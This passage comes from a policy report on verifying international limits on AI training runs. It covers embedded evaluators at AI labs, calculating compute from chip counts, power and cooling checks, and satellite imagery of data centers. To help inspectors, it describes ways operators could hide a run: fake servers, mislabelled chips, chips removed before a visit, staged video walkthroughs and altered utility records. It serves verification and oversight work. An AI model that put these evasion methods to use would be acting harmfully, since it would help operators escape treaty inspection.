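The closest working precedent is a set of voluntary arrangements at American AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace but kept the power to require some redactions.

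METR's first assessment under these terms estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessors interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data that included training compute. Anthropic therefore showed outsiders some of the figures that inspectors would want, which is encouraging for the access view. But the assessors had eleven weeks and the company's cooperation, and they weren't looking for a hidden run.

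METR could publish much less than it saw at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended on missing information. Anthropic considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive, so the redactions are likely to cover the subjects that matter for verifying a training run.

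OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. Their access is limited, and they may explain the limits publicly. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks, and OpenAI approves each staff member. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

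Contact with staff is also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's assessors without being on OpenAI's pre-approved list, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that the assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Such terms would severely hamper inspectors looking for a hidden run, because an employee who knew about it would be unlikely to be on the approved list.

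Companies have reason to be cautious about what inspectors see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said the labs feared that assessors would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the assessors work. Another source said that the information assessors need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property. Those assessors were American nonprofits, and American companies will worry far more about a team that reports to a council that includes China.

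Readers outside the company have to take the assessors' word for much of this. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report, Anthropic declined to provide the full version. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this made the work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". A treaty council would be in a similar position if the host could edit the inspectors' report. The chemical treaty avoids this by letting the host ask for confidential details to be withheld but leaving the decision to the treaty organization. The organization keeps the sensitive evidence in its own files.

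## Estimating the largest possible training run from a count of chips

A host that won't show its code may still let inspectors walk through the server halls and count. A chip count reveals very little about how a company trains its models. With a few other figures, though, it gives inspectors an upper limit on any run the site could have done by itself:

maximum training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds available

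The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same calculation to developers who need to know whether a model passes a threshold in the AI Act. If a site has several kinds of chip, the developer averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each kind. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30% from developers, who know what they ran. Inspectors have to find or assume all four terms, so their margin will be wider.

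### Peak speed and number format

Once inspectors know a chip's model, they can look up its peak speed, but the listed figure may be twice the speed that applies to most training. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern. Training rarely uses it. The ordinary "dense" speed is half as high, so *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes training Turkish legal-language models on H100s, uses a peak of 989 trillion. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) makes the same correction for NVIDIA's GB200 racks and gets 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per accelerator. NVIDIA gives dense training speeds for its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, so an inspector who halved those would underestimate the largest possible training run.

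The number format can make a bigger difference. Chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less precise. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A Rubin accelerator reaches 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit. The usual rule that 8-bit doubles the speed would therefore underestimate Rubin's 8-bit speed by more than a factor of two.

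The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Under a treaty that did the same, a training run in 8-bit arithmetic could reach the threshold much sooner than one in 16-bit. Inspectors can't tell the format by looking at a rack, so they have to assume the fastest format in which anyone can train well to get a safe upper limit. Reflection, an AI company, still used mostly 16-bit arithmetic for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but researchers are working on pre-training in 4-bit.

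### Utilization

No training run uses a chip's full speed. Chips wait for data from memory and for gradients from other chips, and they stand idle while the software recovers from a failure. Recent runs have used a surprisingly small share of the peak:

- Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 accelerators. Utilization was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% once the slow periods after restarts were included. In later training on longer documents it fell to 13.7% and then 7.7%.
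- *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% for a run on up to 512 accelerators. A later stage on 64 accelerators averaged about 8%.
- *Mecellem Models* gives about 20% for one of its models, on up to 400 H100s.
- The Information reported that xAI was getting about 11% from its roughly 500,000 accelerators. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting past 40%.

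A figure of 40% is about twice what these developers achieved, so it is a reasonable upper limit, though not a physical one. The website If Anyone Builds It, which publishes an annotated version of the MIRI draft treaty, assumes 50% and calls its assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Inspectors who wanted to be more cautious could use 50%, which would raise every total below by a quarter.

Inspectors also need to know which peak speed a utilization figure refers to. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports the utilization of its 4-bit runs as a percentage of the chip's 16-bit peak, to compare how fast training progresses. Multiplying that percentage by the 4-bit peak would overstate the size of the run several times over.

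In principle, inspectors could measure utilization instead of assuming it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that H100s already have counters that track operations. But those counters are for debugging, and software reads them through the chip's firmware, so a reading is reliable only if the operator hasn't tampered with the firmware.

### The start date

Nothing on a chip shows when a training run began, but inspectors can work out the earliest possible date. A run can't have started before the chips arrived and the building had power, and delivery records and satellite images would help date both. If the treaty is recent, inspectors might count from the day it took effect instead.

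If a site is growing, an inspector needs to do a separate calculation for each period. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Memphis site at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and projected about 1.8 million for early 2027. If the site grows as projected, using the later figure for the whole time between those dates would overstate the total computation by up to 64%.

Developers limit how long they let a run continue, because someone who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Even so, longer training times account for about a third of the growth in the largest runs since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A violator who couldn't buy better chips would also have less reason to stop and start again. The examples below assume a run of 90 days, which is long compared with the 22 days Reflection spent pre-training Beam, but a patient violator might train for longer.

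### A worked example

Suppose inspectors find 100,000 H100s. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilization, the site can do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the largest run the site could complete in that time is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The site would need about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP and about seven hours to reach 10^24.

NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with Vera Rubin racks allow the same calculation for current hardware. Such a site has 40,000 accelerators in about 556 racks. This table compares the two sites, again at 40% utilization.

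| Site and number format | FLOP/s | Total in 90 days | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 4 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 8 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 40,000 Rubins, 16-bit | 6.4 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.3 hours | 18 days |
| 40,000 Rubins, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1 hour | 4 days |
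| 40,000 Rubins, 4-bit | 5.6 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^27 | 30 minutes | 2 days |

The Rubin site has fewer than half as many accelerators but a higher limit in every format. The limits in its 8-bit and 4-bit rows are probably too high for a real run, because memory and network links don't speed up as much as arithmetic does, so the chips would spend more time waiting. To leave those rows out, inspectors would need evidence that nobody can train efficiently in those formats, and that evidence could go out of date between inspections.

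In 16-bit, the H100 site would need almost five months to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### Which sites a count can clear

Inspectors can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how much hardware a prohibited run would need. The next table gives the minimum for a 90-day run at 40% utilization.

| Limit on a run | H100s needed, 16-bit | Vera Rubin racks needed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | less than 1 |
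| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 26 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 255 |

Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a chip count is very useful. A site with 100,000 H100s would fall short of the limit by a factor of three using 16-bit arithmetic, and would still fall short using 8-bit. Inspectors could therefore rule out a violation by that site alone without examining any logs. However, this conclusion depends on the length of the run, because the same site would pass the limit after about 145 days in 8-bit.

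Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a chip count could rule out a violation at almost no data centers, because a single Vera Rubin rack could reach the limit in about 100 days in 16-bit or 23 days in 8-bit. Even a cluster just under the draft's monitoring cutoff of 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs prior approval. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to do so.

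A large site will have enough capacity to break a low limit whether or not its operator has done anything wrong. Inspectors would have expected that capacity before they came, so finding it should hardly raise suspicion.

### Counting the chips within a few days

US export controls offer the closest existing model for a chip inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, needs to know whether chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection could work. Before the visit, the company would send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the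 company's equipment records and take photographs.

In an export inspection, a dishonest company wants to hide that chips have left the site. The operator of a secret training run would usually want the site to look smaller or slower than it is. Inspectors should therefore check the inventory against the site and the site against the inventory. For the first check, they should pick serial numbers from the inventory and ask to see those chips, which would reveal any that have left. For the second, they should pick positions on the floor plan, open the equipment there and look it up in the inventory. This would reveal chips that the operator never declared, which could fill a whole hall and would be missed by an inspector who worked only from the operator's list.

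The inspectors would begin by walking through every room and counting the racks, which should be possible in a day at a site with a few hundred. In the kind of rack Reflection used, 18 servers hold 72 accelerators, so inspectors could count the servers from the aisle and open a few to confirm that each holds four.

Both sides would have to agree on what counts as a chip. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the Vera Rubin rack has 72 accelerators, but 1,296 chips if the count includes its other processors and memory. NVIDIA also sells a "superchip" that combines two accelerators with a general-purpose processor. Counting each superchip as one chip would understate the site's capacity by half.

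#### Serial numbers and fake servers

Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, and inspectors can read it both on the hardware and through software, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A sticker or a software display is easy to falsify on its own, so it is useful to check that the two numbers match.

A US criminal case from 2026 shows how someone might try to fool an inspector. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone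 present, examining labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. For stronger confirmation, inspectors could check a powered-on chip's identity by sending it a challenge that can only be answered with the secret key inside it.

Those tests would also catch fakes at a suspected data center, but a working chip might pass a quick look if the operator had labeled it as a slower model. Inspectors could open the server and compare the chip's size, memory and cooling plate with the manufacturer's drawings. They could also time the chip on a known calculation. If it ran faster than the labeled model can, the label would be wrong. A slow result would be weaker evidence that the label was right, because an operator can limit a chip's speed in software.

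#### Video and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which data center staff carry a camera and an outside auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might ask them to open a particular rack, show a serial number, or hold up a code that the auditor has just sent. If the host accepted such a walkthrough during the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows before entry, inspectors would have a record of the racks to compare with what they found on arrival.

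Avellar and Grunewald rate video below a physical visit, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a room that doesn't exist. Unpredictable requests make such a feed harder to fake. They also suggest fixed cameras that sign their own footage, with each camera in view of another that would record any tampering. The IAEA uses sealed cameras to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. Fixed cameras would need to be in place before the suspicion arose, whereas a live video walkthrough needs only a phone and a cooperative employee. The walkthrough is therefore more useful at short notice, but it is also easier to stage.

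In another of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals, an authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request came, though it might not have been in its declared rack. This check can help inspectors find out whether declared chips have left a site, but it can't reveal undeclared ones.

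### How many racks to open

Inspectors can also test the inventory by opening a random sample of racks. If the operator has misdeclared 5% of all the racks, for instance by listing newer chips as older ones, inspectors who open 59 racks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack, because the chance that all 59 are correct is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%.

The sample size hardly depends on the size of the site. Inspectors would still open 59 racks at a site with thousands, and would need to open 45 at a site with only 100. Detecting a smaller share takes a much larger sample: to have the same chance of finding a misdeclared 1%, they would need to open 299.

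Inspectors would also have to look at every server in each rack they opened. If the operator had changed only one server in 18, and inspectors opened one server per rack, they would need to visit about 1,080 racks for the same 95% chance. They could save time by reading all the serial numbers through the rack's own software, provided they checked some by hand.

The staffing looks manageable. Shavit estimates that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, including checks for physical tampering. At that pace, ten inspectors could examine one chip from each of 59 racks in a day and a half, while colleagues read serial numbers and counted servers.

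If all 59 sampled racks match the inventory, inspectors can be 95% confident that the operator has misdeclared less than 5% of the racks. This holds only if they drew the sample themselves, the host could not move equipment after the draw, and no rack was off limits. When a host closes part of a hall under managed access, the result covers only the open part.

An undetected 5% of racks would make little difference to the site's maximum capacity. If those racks held chips four times as fast as the declared ones, the total would rise by 15%, less than the 25% increase from assuming 50% utilization instead of 40%. But 5% of the H100 site is 5,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. If the limit on training runs were that low, inspectors would have to open nearly every rack.

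Shavit's calculations for a different kind of sampling have the same pattern. He proposes that chips regularly save a record of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could identify a prohibited run by examining even one chip used in it. For an owner of 100,000 chips, he calculates that only 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would require 24,300 inspections, because the run would involve far fewer chips.

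### What can throw off the count

Mixed hardware is common at sites that grew quickly. Colossus 1, xAI's older data center in Memphis, has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware. H200s have the same peak speed as H100s. If each GB200 is one accelerator, the GB200s make up 9% of the chips but 20% of the site's peak 16-bit speed. If the 20,000 figure counts superchips with two accelerators each, their share of the speed is about a third. In either case, an inspector who treated every chip as an H100 would underestimate the largest possible training run.

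The mixture also makes training less efficient, because the faster chips in a run usually have to wait for the slowest group. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, describes this as a significant problem. Inspectors should still count the faster chips at full speed when setting an upper limit, because the operator could use them for a separate run or give them a larger share of the work.

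A company or government that designs its own accelerators may not publish their peak speed, in which case inspectors would have to rely on the designer's documents and their own tests. They could roughly check the resulting figure against the chips' power consumption, since a new chip is unlikely to be many times more efficient than the best ones on the market.

Spare chips can make a site look more capable than it was. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 accelerators in each rack for its main job. It kept the other eight ready to replace any that failed, and gave them less important work until then. Inspectors estimating an upper limit should count such spares. They should also count boxed chips in a storeroom if there are enough servers and network ports to use them.

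Broken chips explain small gaps in an inventory but not large ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year. If several thousand were missing, the operator would have to show where they went.

A more serious possibility is that someone removed working chips just before the visit. Inspectors could look for empty rack positions, unused cooling connections and network ports with no machine attached, and compare them with the delivery records and the list of vehicles that left after the host received notice. If they couldn't explain the empty positions, they should calculate the limit as if each one had held the fastest chip that fits. The result might be far too high, but it would still be a valid upper limit, and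 the operator could lower it by producing the missing chips.

Even a perfect count of the chips at a site leaves out computation done elsewhere. An operator could bring in a checkpoint from another data center and finish training it here, or run one job across several sites. The European Commission tells developers who build on existing weights to include the computation that produced those weights, so a model's legal total may be more than this site could have performed. A short final stage could by itself violate the MIRI draft, which bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. The H100 site could perform that much computation in about 42 minutes.

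### The upper limit and the likely size

Everything so far concerns the largest possible run. To estimate what an operator actually did, inspectors would replace each generous assumption with a likely value, which could make the estimate several times smaller. Reflection published enough about Beam's pre-training to compare the two estimates.

| | Inspector's upper limit | What Reflection reported |
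|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 6,912 in 96 racks | 6,144 in use |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Utilization | 40% | 18% |
| Time | 21.9 days | 77% of 21.9 days |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The 77% is the share of time that contributed to the finished model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. The software had to recover 103 times during the run.

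A second estimate, calculated from the model instead of the hardware, provides a check. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, where a token is a word or part of a word. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within about 10%, which is good evidence that the formula works when the inputs are right.

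The table's upper limit of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is more than three times too high, even though it assumes that the inspectors knew the exact length of the run. Under a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, they could not have used the chip count to clear the site, although the pre-training was well below the threshold, or to show a violation. To accuse an operator, they would need a low estimate that still exceeded the threshold, and that requires knowing what the chips were doing.

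Reinforcement learning makes the likely size of a training run harder to judge. Reflection used about 10,500 accelerators for reinforcement learning over about four weeks. For every accelerator updating the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 were running inference to generate attempts at tasks. The total for those four weeks could be several times larger if a treaty counts the inference. The European Commission's guidelines count computation that generates private training data, even data that the developer throws away. Inspectors would need an equally clear rule before they could compare an estimate with a limit.

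If a site has enough chips for a prohibited run, the count alone cannot clear it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method for such sites called "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a record of what its chips did and lets others verify it. Inspectors use the chip count to work out the total chip-hours available, then subtract the hours they have verified. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the operator is cleared.

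The lower the compute limit, the more of the site's chip time the records have to account for. The site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for a little over two thirds of the total to rule one out. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 700,000 chip-hours, which the whole site could supply in seven hours, so the operator would have to account for 99.7% of the total.

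## Power and cooling as a check on the chip count

Even a careful chip count can miss machines in a room that the host never mentioned or kept closed under managed access. Those machines still need electricity, usually supplied through the same substation as the rest of the site. Inspectors can therefore calculate how much power the declared chips should use and compare it with the meter reading. If the site uses far more, it may have undeclared machines.

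### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation in two steps:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

total site power = IT power × PUE

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the fans, memory and other processors in its server, and the factor of 1.14 allows for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of total site power to IT power, so it accounts for cooling, electrical losses and lighting.

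Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s. At about 1 kW of server power per chip, they draw 100 MW. The site's main meter reads 130 MW. Leaving out the factor of 1.14 for the moment, whether anything is missing depends on the PUE:

| PUE | IT power if the meter reads 130 MW | Difference from the declared 100 MW | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 118 MW | +18 MW | About 18,000 undeclared chips |
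| 1.2 | 108 MW | +8 MW | About 8,000 undeclared chips |
| 1.3 | 100 MW | 0 | Nothing missing |
| 1.4 | 93 MW | −7 MW | Some declared chips idle or absent |

At 40% utilization, 18,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, but would need more than five months to reach 10^26.

All four PUEs are plausible. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak load for large cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, while Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Inspectors shouldn't take the operator's word for the PUE, because an operator with undeclared chips would want them to think its cooling was inefficient.

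With the 1.14 put back, the declared chips account for 114 MW of IT power, and at a PUE of 1.1 only about 4 MW is unexplained. That is enough for fewer than 4,000 more chips, so ordinary switches and storage could explain most of the power that had suggested 18,000 hidden chips.

The estimate also depends on the power assumed per chip. NVIDIA rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or almost 1.3 kW per chip. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured one such server during training and never saw it draw more than about 8.4 kW (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues combined those measurements with published data from larger clusters and found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rating, or about 0.97 kW per chip (*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty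 in AI Training*, 2025). Inspectors who used the rated figure would overestimate the declared servers' draw by about 30 MW, so more than 30,000 extra chips could run without pushing the total above what the inspectors expected.

Newkirk and colleagues also built a model that predicts a server's power from the number of operations it performs. Its average error was about 11%, compared with 27–37% for estimates based on the server's power rating. But in a 100 MW data center, an 11% error equals the power used by 11,000 chips, so inspectors would do better to measure the power than to predict it.

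### Measurements inside the building

The most useful instruments are submeters, which measure the electricity going to one part of a site. Inspectors could calculate the PUE themselves with submeters on the cables to the server halls and on the cooling plant. If cooling and other overhead took 16 MW of the 130 MW, the remaining 114 MW would match the expected draw of the declared chips.

The submeter readings should also add up to the main meter's reading, after an allowance for electrical losses. If they fall short, some cable leads to equipment that no submeter covers, and inspectors should trace it. Inspectors could also clamp their own sensors around the main cables to check the operator's readings.

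To find out how much power the declared chips draw, inspectors could ask the operator to pause computing in one hall for a few minutes and see how far the hall's submeter reading falls. Customers might notice the pause, so the host would probably agree to this only for part of the site.

The cooling water provides a check that doesn't depend on any electrical meter, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat:

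heat removed = flow of water × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

One liter of water per second carries away about 4.2 kW for each degree Celsius that it warms, so a site must pump about 2,400 liters per second to remove 100 MW with a rise of 10 °C. Inspectors could measure the flow with ultrasonic sensors strapped to the outside of the pipes. They would need accurate thermometers, since an error of half a degree in a ten-degree rise would change the estimate by 5 MW, the power used by about 5,000 chips. They would also have to include the heat that leaves the servers through the air.

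Even if all these measurements together reduced the uncertainty to 1% of the servers' 100 MW, 1,000 chips could still go undetected. Those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Power accounting can therefore reveal an undeclared hall, but it can't rule out a violation of the lowest proposed limit.

A power check can also miss a change of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and Huawei's Horinger site about 480. An operator who replaced old chips with new ones could more than double a site's computing capacity without using more electricity. Inspectors would have to examine the chips to detect the swap.

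### What the installed equipment reveals

A power meter doesn't register machines that the operator has switched off or removed, but the transformers, switchgear and chillers that served them are much harder to remove within a day or two. Inspectors can read the capacity of this equipment from its nameplates and ask, for example, why a site with 114 MW of declared computing equipment has cooling for 200 MW.

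A data center may have more power and cooling capacity than its chips need for innocent reasons. Operators install spare chillers in case some fail, size the plant for the hottest days, and build ahead of chip deliveries. In Horinger's data center district, only about 76% of the rack space is reportedly in use, so finding a quarter of a site's capacity unused would be weak evidence that someone had removed machines. That evidence would be stronger if inspectors had also found signs of missing chips during the chip count.

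Low power or cooling capacity is more conclusive than high capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found nearly identical three-story buildings in all three zones of the campus. The buildings in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Inspectors with limited time could leave such buildings until last.

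Some cooling and power equipment comes on trailers. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1,390 MW of fixed cooling in early 2027 and thinks mobile coolers could raise this to 1,500 MW. Backup generators are not always a good guide to a site's power capacity either. Operators often install enough to power the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less.

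### The utility's records

The electricity company's records go back months or years, and the operator can't edit them. The operator may not keep its own detailed readings that long. Newkirk and colleagues note that researchers usually can't retrieve real-time power measurements months after a training run.

Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors could convert a data center's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but caution that the estimate may be precise enough to catch only large violations. They cite a precedent in economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the official figures were too high.

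Power records can lower the upper limit set by the chip count. Suppose the site with 100,000 H100s used 108 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over 90 days, an average of 50 MW. Even at a PUE of 1.1, no more than 98 GWh reached the computing equipment. At 1 kW per chip, that is 98 million chip-hours, less than half of the 216 million available. The largest possible run falls from about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^26. Inspectors should allow some margin, because chips that run more slowly can do more work per kilowatt-hour.

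The energy total only puts a limit on how much training an operator could have done. When Latif and colleagues trained the same image model with larger batches of data, the energy needed fell by a factor of four, so two operators who used the same amount of electricity could have done very different amounts of training.

A load history can also suggest when a run took place. If a run occupied most of a site, the load would probably climb within hours, stay high for weeks apart from dips when the software restarted, and then drop. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would use about 69 GWh for the servers alone, or about what the example site would use in a month at full capacity. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.7 GWh. With cooling included, that is roughly 1% of the site's monthly use, too little to pick out of the total.

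Work other than training can produce the same power curve. Customers' questions tend to follow the working day, but an operator can keep the load flat by running large batches of inference in the quiet hours. A scientific simulation might run at full power for weeks. A new tenant can change the pattern suddenly. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take over all of that site's computing capacity. New buildings also raise power use in steps. Epoch AI estimates that construction raised Colossus 2's IT power from 239 MW in October 2025 to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June.

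Inspectors could rule out some of these explanations with construction dates and contracts. They would then have a list of periods to ask about when they review the job logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers classifying a chip's work from its power use, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state were trying to defeat it.

#### Sites that generate their own power

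Utility records cover only the electricity that the utility supplies. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers. The data company Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 can draw about 300 MW from the grid and another 198 MW from its own turbines. The utility's records could therefore omit up to two fifths of the site's power. The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state border in Mississippi, so an inspector at Colossus 2 would need records from a second jurisdiction.

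Pipeline companies usually meter the gas they deliver, so inspectors could estimate the electricity generated from it, though less precisely than from an electricity meter. They should also ask about batteries, which can smooth out the load the utility records.

A more serious problem is that a government running a secret project might be able to change the records if it controls the utility. Inspectors would then want records that are harder to alter together, such as the utility's bills, the grid operator's data and fuel records from nearby power plants.

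### What satellites showed before anyone visited

Analysts have estimated the capacity of several large data centers from overhead images, and company documents later confirmed some of the results. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated their cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. SpaceX later reported about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW in a securities filing.

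Satellite images can also contradict a company's claims. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale cluster for AI training, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. That month, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar case in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

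Estimating a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment depends on identifying that equipment correctly. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied. But when it mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An inspector could settle most of these questions by walking around the building.

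Converting power into computing capacity adds more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye had to use Huawei's sales to infer which chips were at Horinger. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even so, the range could be enough to tell whether the site had the capacity for some training runs. In 90 days at 40% utilization, the low end would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, while the high end would fall short of 10^27 even in 8-bit arithmetic.

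Signs of activity are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations from parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers and colored smears in the images where fans were turning. These signs show that a building is running, but not how hard. Thermal images might reveal more. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use such imagery to study the heat from operating data centers. Repeated images might show a site cooling down after its operator learned of an inspection, if the satellite passed over at the right time.

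Satellite images can't show who is using a data center or what kind of work they are running there. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, but names ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips. The evidence that the campus is used for training comes from VNET's own description.

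## Telling whether the machines are training

An operator that has declared all its chips can still run a prohibited job on them without making the chip count or total electricity use look wrong. To catch the job in progress, inspectors would have to recognize training from how the machines exchange data or draw power.

### Why a large run needs fast links

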